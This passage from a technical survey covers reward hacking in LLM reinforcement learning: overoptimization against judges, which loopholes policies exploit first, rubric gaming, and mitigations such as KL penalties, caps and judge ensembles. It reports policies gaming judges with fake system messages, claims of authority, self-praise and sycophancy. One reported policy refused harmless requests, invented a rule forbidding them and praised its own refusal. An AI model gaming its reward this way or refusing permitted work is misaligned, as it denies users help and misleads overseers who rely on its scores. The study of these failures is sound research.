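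*GenRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to a policy that writes rubrics. Each rubric item gets its own reward, and the punctuation between items receives the reward for the whole list. This division is unusually easy to make because the output consists of separate items. *Grad2Reward* (2026) covers open-ended tasks more generally and turns a judge's single true-or-false verdict on a criterion into rewards for parts of the response.

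*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge that reads a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. On harmful requests, the judge finds the first sentence that shows awareness of the danger. The response gets a higher score the earlier this sentence comes, and zero if there is none. The reward is this score multiplied by another for the safety of the whole reasoning. The safety score alone could still give something like 0.3 to reasoning that goes along with a harmful request without spelling out instructions. The reward is still one number for the whole response, so the position of the sentence affects how much reward the response gets but not which tokens receive it.

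### Harm in a sentence and harm in the whole

Safety looks like a good case for finer credit assignment, because one sentence can ruin an otherwise good response. If nine sentences about cleaners are sound and the tenth recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, a single low score makes all ten less likely. Penalizing only the tenth would preserve the rest.

However, the policy can go wrong before the harmful sentence. Suppose the policy opens half of its responses to a harmful request with "Sure", and 90% of those go on to give the instructions, while the other half of its responses are all safe. If safe responses score 1 and harmful ones 0, the expected score is 0.55 at the start and 0.1 after "Sure". Within a harmful response, the opening therefore accounts for −0.45 and the instructions for only −0.1. A judge that marks the harmful sentence would put the whole penalty on the instructions.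 If the program passes none of that penalty back to earlier tokens, it won't discourage the policy from opening with "Sure".

Harm can also come from several sentences together, which makes its cause hard to find by deleting each sentence in turn and having the judge score the rest. If two sentences give the same dangerous instruction, deleting either one leaves the response harmful, so neither is identified as a cause. If two pieces of information are dangerous only in combination, deleting either one makes the response safe, so each gets the full blame even though it might be acceptable in another answer. If the problem is a missing warning, there is no sentence to blame.

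Khandoga and colleagues had a similar difficulty with code. Masking gave no gain on a set of Python problems, where the best scores were 53.7% with their weights and 54.2% without. They suggest that a program works only if several parts are right, so no single span matters as much as a key calculation does in mathematics. They also note that their method searched for arithmetic, which may explain the result just as well.

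When the harm comes from a combination of parts or from something the response leaves out, it is safer to keep one score for the whole response and accept the extra noise. Potential-based shaping can still help because it leaves the total unchanged, but its partial scores may predict the final score poorly in these cases. There is little direct evidence either way. The largest gains with learned judges in this section come from tests of general helpfulness, and the clearest evidence that a method found the right tokens comes from arithmetic.

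Each local reward also gives the policy another target to exploit. If every sentence that a judge finds safe earns 0.1, the policy can raise its reward by adding harmless filler. If noticing danger early earns a reward, the policy can learn to open with a stock remark about safety, although multiplying that reward by a score for the whole reasoning limits the gain. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* computes the rubric advantage separately from the main advantage, so that a response can't inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. With potential-based shaping, filler earns nothing unless it raises the final score, but that score can be wrong.

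## How a policy comes to exploit its judge

A policy can learn to exploit its judge's errors without any information about where they are. It samples many responses, and by chance one of them contains something the judge wrongly rewards. The update makes that response more likely, so the next batch contains more responses like it, and the judge rewards those too. An error that affected one response in a hundred at the start of training can eventually account for most of the reward.

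A small change to the coin-flip example shows this. Suppose the first token has a third option, C, where the response claims to contain a warning but doesn't. The judge still scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, which match their gold scores. But it scores C at 1.0 because of the false claim, while C's gold score is 0.5. The policy initially chooses A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1% of the time.

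If each option has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the option's probability times the difference between its score and the average score, here 0.802. That gives 0.0485 for A, −0.0505 for B and 0.002 for C. Early training therefore consists almost entirely of replacing B with A, and both the judge's average score and the gold score climb towards 0.9. C becomes rarer, because A takes probability from it too. Once B has almost gone, C is the only option that scores above the average. As long as the policy samples it occasionally, C slowly replaces A. The judge's average score keeps rising to 1.0, while the gold score falls to 0.5, well below where it started.

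### The gold score rises, then falls

Researchers call this rise and fall *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out its shape for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters supplied the gold labels. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons and then optimized a policy against each of them, either with PPO or with best-of-N sampling. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used its KL divergence from the starting policy, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

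$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for reinforcement learning at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A policy whose KL divergence is 7.4 times that of the best one is therefore back at the gold score it started with. For best-of-N sampling the factor is 4.

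Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy of six billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors alone do not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the gold score and the judge's error were independent and normally distributed. Selecting for high judge scores would then partly select for responses whose errors happened to be positive, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the judge's, but it would keep rising. The reward models must therefore also have had errors of another kind, such as overrating responses that the starting policy rarely wrote.

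Their data did not yield a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in the gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

The derivation assumes that the gold scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $n$ such draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

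The formula closely fitted the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But the experiments used best-of-N sampling and reweighting of the starting policy's responses, so they did not test the formula on a policy that learns over many updates.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

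Most judges have many flaws, and these curves do not show which one a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{false-pass rate}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given pattern, and the false-pass rate is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training. Both shares matter because training will not reinforce a pattern that the policy never produces or that the judge always rejects.

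Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. The researchers studied 14 known patterns of worthless response, including meaningless symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and text posing as a system message. Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that followed the pattern, gave a wrong answer and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

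The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-pass rate in six, and the highest starting frequency in only two.

Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments to separate the two factors. Each used two patterns, chosen so that exposure pointed to one and a single factor pointed to the other. Each step had 256 responses. The numbers from one run are below.

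| Pattern | Share of the starting policy's responses | False-pass rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60, although the judge passed the second more often, nine times out of ten. Testing only the judge would therefore have pointed to the wrong pattern. The policy wrote the first pattern almost four times as often, so it earned more than twice as many rewards per step from it. In another run, 1.40% of responses claimed that a proof exists, and the judge passed 90% of them, for an exposure of 3.2. Fake system messages made up 1.87% of responses, but the judge passed only 30% of them, for an exposure of 1.4. In that run the policy exploited the less frequent pattern, the claim that a proof exists. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy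 would exploit in all six runs.

It also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, exploitation began after about 280 steps divided by the exposure. For the run in the table, this predicts a start at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. In all six of these runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, because it describes the starting policy. In three of four runs where the first pattern had the lower false-pass rate, the other pattern later took over, because a pattern's advantage depends on the average pass rate in its group. At the start the judge accepted 21% to 22% of all responses, so both patterns in the table scored well above average. Once the claim of authority fills most of a group, the average is close to its own pass rate of 61%, and it has little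 advantage left. A pattern that passes 90% of the time still has an advantage if the policy still produces it. In the run in the table, the policy had stopped producing that pattern, so the first one stayed in place.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns, which would have put even their combined exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. In three control runs without planting, the policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments are good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but much weaker evidence about how soon it would find such a flaw unaided, or about flaws that nobody has listed.

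### Why hard prompts were the problem

Lyu and colleagues ran each combination of judge and starting policy on a set of hard problems and a set of easy ones. The original model solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened, even though some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4 on easy problems.

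The judges were equally lenient on hard and easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the responses that followed a pattern in each set. But early in training, the exploitable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. GRPO gives a passing response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

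Rejected exploits count as well. If a pattern passes with probability $f$ and the average response with probability $q$, the pattern's average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

For the claim of authority, with $f = 0.61$, this is about 0.98 when 21% of responses pass and −0.06 when 64% do. On easy problems, the policy does slightly better by solving them, so training makes the claim rarer. The policy gains from exploiting a flaw in the judge on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

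The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources. The researchers calculate that without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an accepted exploit would still get about twice the advantage on hard problems.

### Wrong answers that read well

A person reading the exploits in those experiments would spot them at once, but exploitation can also look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school math problems. The judges received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution was right. Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs per pair and no KL penalty.

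Judge acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. But the policy's accuracy on new problems, averaged over runs, rose by no more than four percentage points in any pair, and in several it collapsed. The table shows the seven pairs with the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 33% before training. Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one (AUC). Depth is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge passes, divided by the largest increase possible. If a judge passed 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the depth is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

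| Judge | Judge quality | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after training | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
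| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent, confident solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. In one, every step was correct except the final addition.

Unlike the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did not first rise and then fall. To check whether the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach arithmetic, Wang repeated it with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under the judges is little evidence about them. Its collapse under the weaker judges is better evidence against them, because it still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps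 with correct answers as the reward.

Accuracy on the training responses would have been misleading here. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four pairs and found that most of the rise came from the policy's random samples becoming more like its most probable answer, which had hardly improved.

### Does the judge matter, or the gap?

Wang designed the experiment to test whether exploitation gets worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to its judge, or instead depends on the judge's quality. Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between judge quality and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to exploit.

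Two comparisons chosen in advance are also evidence against using the gap to predict how soon a policy fools its judge. In one, the small policy with the 3B Qwen judge had a wider gap in the judge's favour than the larger policy with the 7B judge, but it fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner.

Twelve pairs cannot settle the question, though. The difference between the two correlations has an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so chance could account for it. The pairs also share judges and policies, which makes them less informative than 12 independent experiments. Above all, only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different generation of models and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The 12 pairs therefore barely test the case that matters most for the gap view, a judge clearly weaker than the policy it trains.

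A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that scored 0.979 on a standard accuracy measure in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model that judge was built from (0.933) in only one. This is compatible with Wang's finding about judge quality, because Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes, which an accuracy test measures, while the policies in Lyu's experiments exploited the judge's errors on strange responses, and an ordinary test contains few of those.

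### Judges that reason before they score

Letting the judge reason in writing should help it catch such mistakes, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that it can also make exploitation harder to see. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings, some with written reasoning and some without, then used these judges to train policies of four to eight billion parameters.

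When the judges did not reason, most policies followed the usual pattern, eventually receiving the top rating from the training judge while their gold ratings rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold rating and delayed the fall, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the gold ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. An 8B Llama policy had learned to exploit both the training judge and the gold judge. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. The policy still met the usual definition of success, because the training judge's reward and the gold ratings had risen together. Adding warnings about the strategy to the gold judge's instructions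 did not help.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a reference model. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. Neither the gold judge's scores nor the benchmark's revealed the problem. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

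Deceiving a small reasoning judge carried over to the large gold judge when the small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its ratings. When Liu and colleagues left out the training on written reasoning and used reinforcement learning alone, the policies fooled only the training judge and received lower gold ratings. For the four-billion-parameter judge, this change lowered agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so agreement on a fixed test set could not have predicted the difference. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per response also led to higher gold ratings than those that wrote about 200 or 40. One plausible explanation is that a judge that reasons like the gold judge makes the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits one can also exploit the other.

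*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), seems at first to contradict this. They trained policies to write stories with online DPO, a method in which the judge picks the better of two fresh responses and the policy moves towards it. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered directly reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

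A difference between the two studies' gold judges may explain this. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered without reasoning, as did the training judges that produced their better-rated policies. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge and the training judges behind the better-rated policies all reasoned. In both studies, the policy did better when its training judge resembled the judge that rated it afterwards. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and when a different model compared a sample of the stories, those from policies trained with judges that answered directly won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Their two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

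In their experiments, a 4B policy reached a higher gold rating with a 14B judge than with a 4B one, so using a judge larger than the policy can help. With a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked sooner for larger policies, around step 320 for a 4B policy and step 130 for an 8B one. Two smaller policies were still near their peaks at the end of the run. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect, but they measured progress by KL divergence, and a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

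### Exploiting a rubric

A rubric's specific criteria should reduce the influence of a judge's vague preferences, but they don't eliminate it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding known biases to a rubric judge. A second judge checked each response for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The program stored the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers could see when a 4B Qwen policy began to optimize for the bonus and do worse on the task.

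The experiments tested four features, each on instruction following and on medical questions. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight combinations. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common among the successful ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
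|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Good wishes to the user | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the feature tended to accompany good responses, as one would expect when all the tokens of a response share the credit for its score. But with only six cases, the odds ratio could be a proxy for something else, such as how often the policy initially used the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two combinations with no exploitation, good wishes in instruction following and the particular format in medicine, had none because the feature was rare.

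A policy may find a flaw in its judge before it can exploit it fully. In five of the six cases, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was the format, which the policy produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format spread.

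Exploitation also reduced what the policy learned from training. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the other two medical biases, the policy finished slightly above its starting score, so it missed most of the improvement but lost no existing ability.

The biases in that study were artificial. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for natural ones. They trained a 7B Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models whether the response really met the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit.

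With the weak judge in medicine, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave much the same curve for the weak judge. The weak judge made three common kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers: it accepted part of a multi-part criterion, gave credit for something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

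A policy can also exploit the rubric when the judge applies it well. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. It had learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation, since about 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that this imbalance was the cause, which would require training on rubrics with different weights.

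A rubric can mislead a policy more mildly by overemphasizing a quality that people generally want. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the rate at which policies agreed with users they should have corrected was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that stressed these values than with those that played them down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values drawn at random pushed the policy in either direction.

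## Limiting exploitation during training

Developers can fix some of a judge's flaws before training. For the remaining flaws, they have to reduce the reward the policy gains from exploiting them, or detect them once the policy starts exploiting them.

### Repairs before training

The easiest way to limit exploitation is to add a rule that rejects a known exploit. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with such rules. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy's first exploit did not change.

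Rules also cover only the exploits that somebody has thought of. Gold labels can reveal others, but labelling the starting policy's ordinary responses finds them slowly, because the responses that a judge overrates are often rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues propose in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) that a trial policy be trained against the flawed judge first, which makes the overrated responses common. They sample from the trial policy with extra weight on its less likely responses, collect gold labels for the samples and use them to correct the judge. The real training run then starts from the original model.

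They tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored completeness and gave credit for vital signs that the policy had invented. A stronger model rewrote the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original policy, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, and gold quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes came from the trial policy, the share fell to 1.0% and gold quality rose to 0.658. Another language model supplied the gold labels in place of physicians. The method requires an extra training run and can reveal only the flaws that the trial policy exploited.

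Leaving out hard prompts may also help, since Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges only on hard problems. This needs no extra compute, but the hard prompts may be the ones that the training is for. A developer could instead fine-tune the policy on good examples until it succeeds more often before starting reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues compared two fixed sets of problems, so their results do not show how well this would work.

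### The KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For each prompt, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual implementation. The program charges each token $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_0)$ and adds the judge's score at the end of the response. A token whose probability has doubled costs $0.69\beta$. The main expense is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has to process every response.

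The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi^\star/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^\star)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^\star$.

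The example from the previous section shows how this affects an exploit. The judge scores A at 0.9, B at 0.7 and the false claim C at 1.0, but C's gold score is 0.5.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Judge's average score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| 0.2 | 71.4% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 0.850 | 0.838 |
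| 0.08 | 86.8% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 0.892 | 0.861 |
| 0.05 | 85.6% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| 0.02 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.975 | 0.600 |

The gold score is highest near $\beta = 0.08$, but the judge's score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so it can't be used to decide when to stop weakening the penalty. Even at the best weight, C is six times as common as before training. The penalty cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ depends only on the judge's score.

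The penalty discourages behaviour that was rare in the starting model. It is $0.70\beta$ for moving entirely to A but $4.61\beta$ for moving entirely to C, because C was rarer at the start. That is useful here, but the penalty would be just as large for a good response that started at 1%. If the starting model often behaves badly, the penalty also slows the correction.

Dandapanthula and colleagues exactly calculated $\pi^\star$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, in a test of sycophancy. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had said they believed, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. With $\beta = 0.25$, the error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% despite the KL penalty.

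Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on an 8B Llama policy with their non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy exploited the judge in every run, much as it did without a penalty. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit to the gold score. One possible reason is that even a weight of 0.1 is small when GRPO normalizes the rewards. At that weight, the formula would allow an exploit that kept an advantage of 1 to become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to an average response. A much larger weight would probably slow exploitation, but it would also slow useful learning.

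### Caps, penalties and separate rewards

A cap on the reward removes the incentive to move from a good response to one that the judge overrates. With a cap of 0.9, A and C get the same reward in the example. Both gain at the expense of B, but A starts out far more common and gains faster, so C never exceeds 2% of responses under exact gradients. To set the cap, the developer has to know roughly how high an honest response can score. If the best honest responses to a hard prompt score only 0.7, an exploit that scores 0.9 still earns a higher reward. A cap also gives the same reward to all good responses that score above it, and it has no effect on yes-or-no verdicts.

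A smooth transformation shrinks differences among high scores without making them equal. With $-e^{-10r}$ in place of $r$, the step from 0.7 to 0.9 is ten times as large as the step from 0.9 to 1.0, instead of twice as large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this by enlarging the small differences. Capping the score at 0.9 avoids the problem because A and C then tie.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compared REINFORCE on transformed rewards with RePULSe, a method that directly lowers the probability of low-reward responses. RePULSe produced fewer bad responses at similar average rewards. According to the paper, a KL penalty forces a tradeoff near convergence. The penalized objective has a single best policy, so making bad responses rarer than they are under that policy must lower the average KL-penalized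 reward.

Developers can also subtract points for known exploits. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for mathematics that loses 0.3 if the reasoning goes in circles and 0.5 if the final answer is not in the required format, with a floor of zero. The floor weakens the penalties for poor responses, because one that would otherwise earn 0.2 can lose only 0.2. Adding terms to the reward can also replace one exploit with another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies exploited a three-billion-parameter judge with very long replies, needless questions and several alternative lines of dialogue in brackets. A reward based on length led to other exploits.

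Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness can prevent the policy from making up for harm with a high helpfulness score. One way is to cap the reward of each unsafe response, as in Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward. Another is to maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The program subtracts harm with a weight $\lambda$, which it adjusts after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average harm} - \text{limit})\big).$$

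The experiments with redistributed rewards described earlier included a learned weight of this kind. With a single score per response, it made the LLaMA policy safer but the Llama 3 policy less safe. A policy can also meet a limit on average harm while still producing a small category of very harmful responses. Neither approach helps if the policy exploits the safety judge.

### What three judges can buy

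Suppose each of three judges passes 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. The table compares two ways of combining their verdicts. The half-shared column assumes that 10% of bad responses contain a pattern that makes all three judges pass them, and that the judges' other false passes are independent.

| Rule | False passes, independent errors | False passes, half shared | False passes, all shared | False rejections, independent errors |
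|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% | 27.1% |

If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote keeps 87% of the signal by the earlier formula $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, compared with 70% for one judge and 72% for the unanimity rule. Unanimity protects better against an exploit that works on only one judge. If that judge always passes the exploit and each of the other two passes it 20% of the time, a majority vote passes it 36% of the time and the unanimity rule passes it 4% of the time.

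If judges share errors, an ensemble can remove most of the early exploitation and still end up no better than a single judge. In the half-shared case, the shared pattern accounts for half of a single judge's false passes but 99% of the false passes under unanimity. That pattern passes every time under all three rules, so once the policy has learned to use it in all its bad responses, the false-pass rate is 100% under each of them.

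Worst-case scoring is the equivalent of unanimity for numerical scores. It uses the lowest of the judges' scores. Suppose three reward models act as judges and each gives an honest response 0.9, while an exploit gets 2.5 from one and 0.5 from the other two. Averaging gives the exploit 1.17, which beats the honest response, but worst-case scoring gives it 0.5. The drawback is that one judge's unfairly low score also becomes the final score.

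*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in training with a single round of preference labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested them over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared fresh responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new judge on the results. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million.

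Averaging the scores of all the judges trained so far was no better than using the newest one, which Wolf and colleagues say agrees with the 2023 results. Averaging and worst-case scoring both worked considerably better with the larger judges, and by the fourth round they came close to the study's best method, training one judge on the labels from all rounds. An ensemble multiplies the number of judge calls, so a single judge with more labels looks like the better use of money when labels are available. The judges in these tests were very small. The five-judge vote that failed in Yue and Vance's experiment used larger models from different laboratories, but they still shared the error that made the vote fail.

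### Referral and debate

Referral sends only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge. If a strong call costs 20 times as much as a weak one and the program refers 10% of responses, judging costs three times as much as with the weak judge alone, rather than 20 times as much. The dialogue experiments suggest that referral could reduce exploitation, because all the exploits that worked on the three-billion-parameter judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not use in training because of its cost and rate limits.

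The weakness of referral is that an exploit often makes the weak judge confident. The judge in the example gives C a perfect score, so a rule based on doubt never refers it. The program can also refer some responses at random. If 1% of responses contain an exploit and a step has 256 responses, checking a random 5% would include the exploit at least once within 20 steps with a probability of about 93%. Checking the highest-scoring responses would usually find it sooner. Both depend on the stronger judge not falling for the same trick, as the gold judge did in Liu and colleagues' study. (The next section returns to referral in safety training.)

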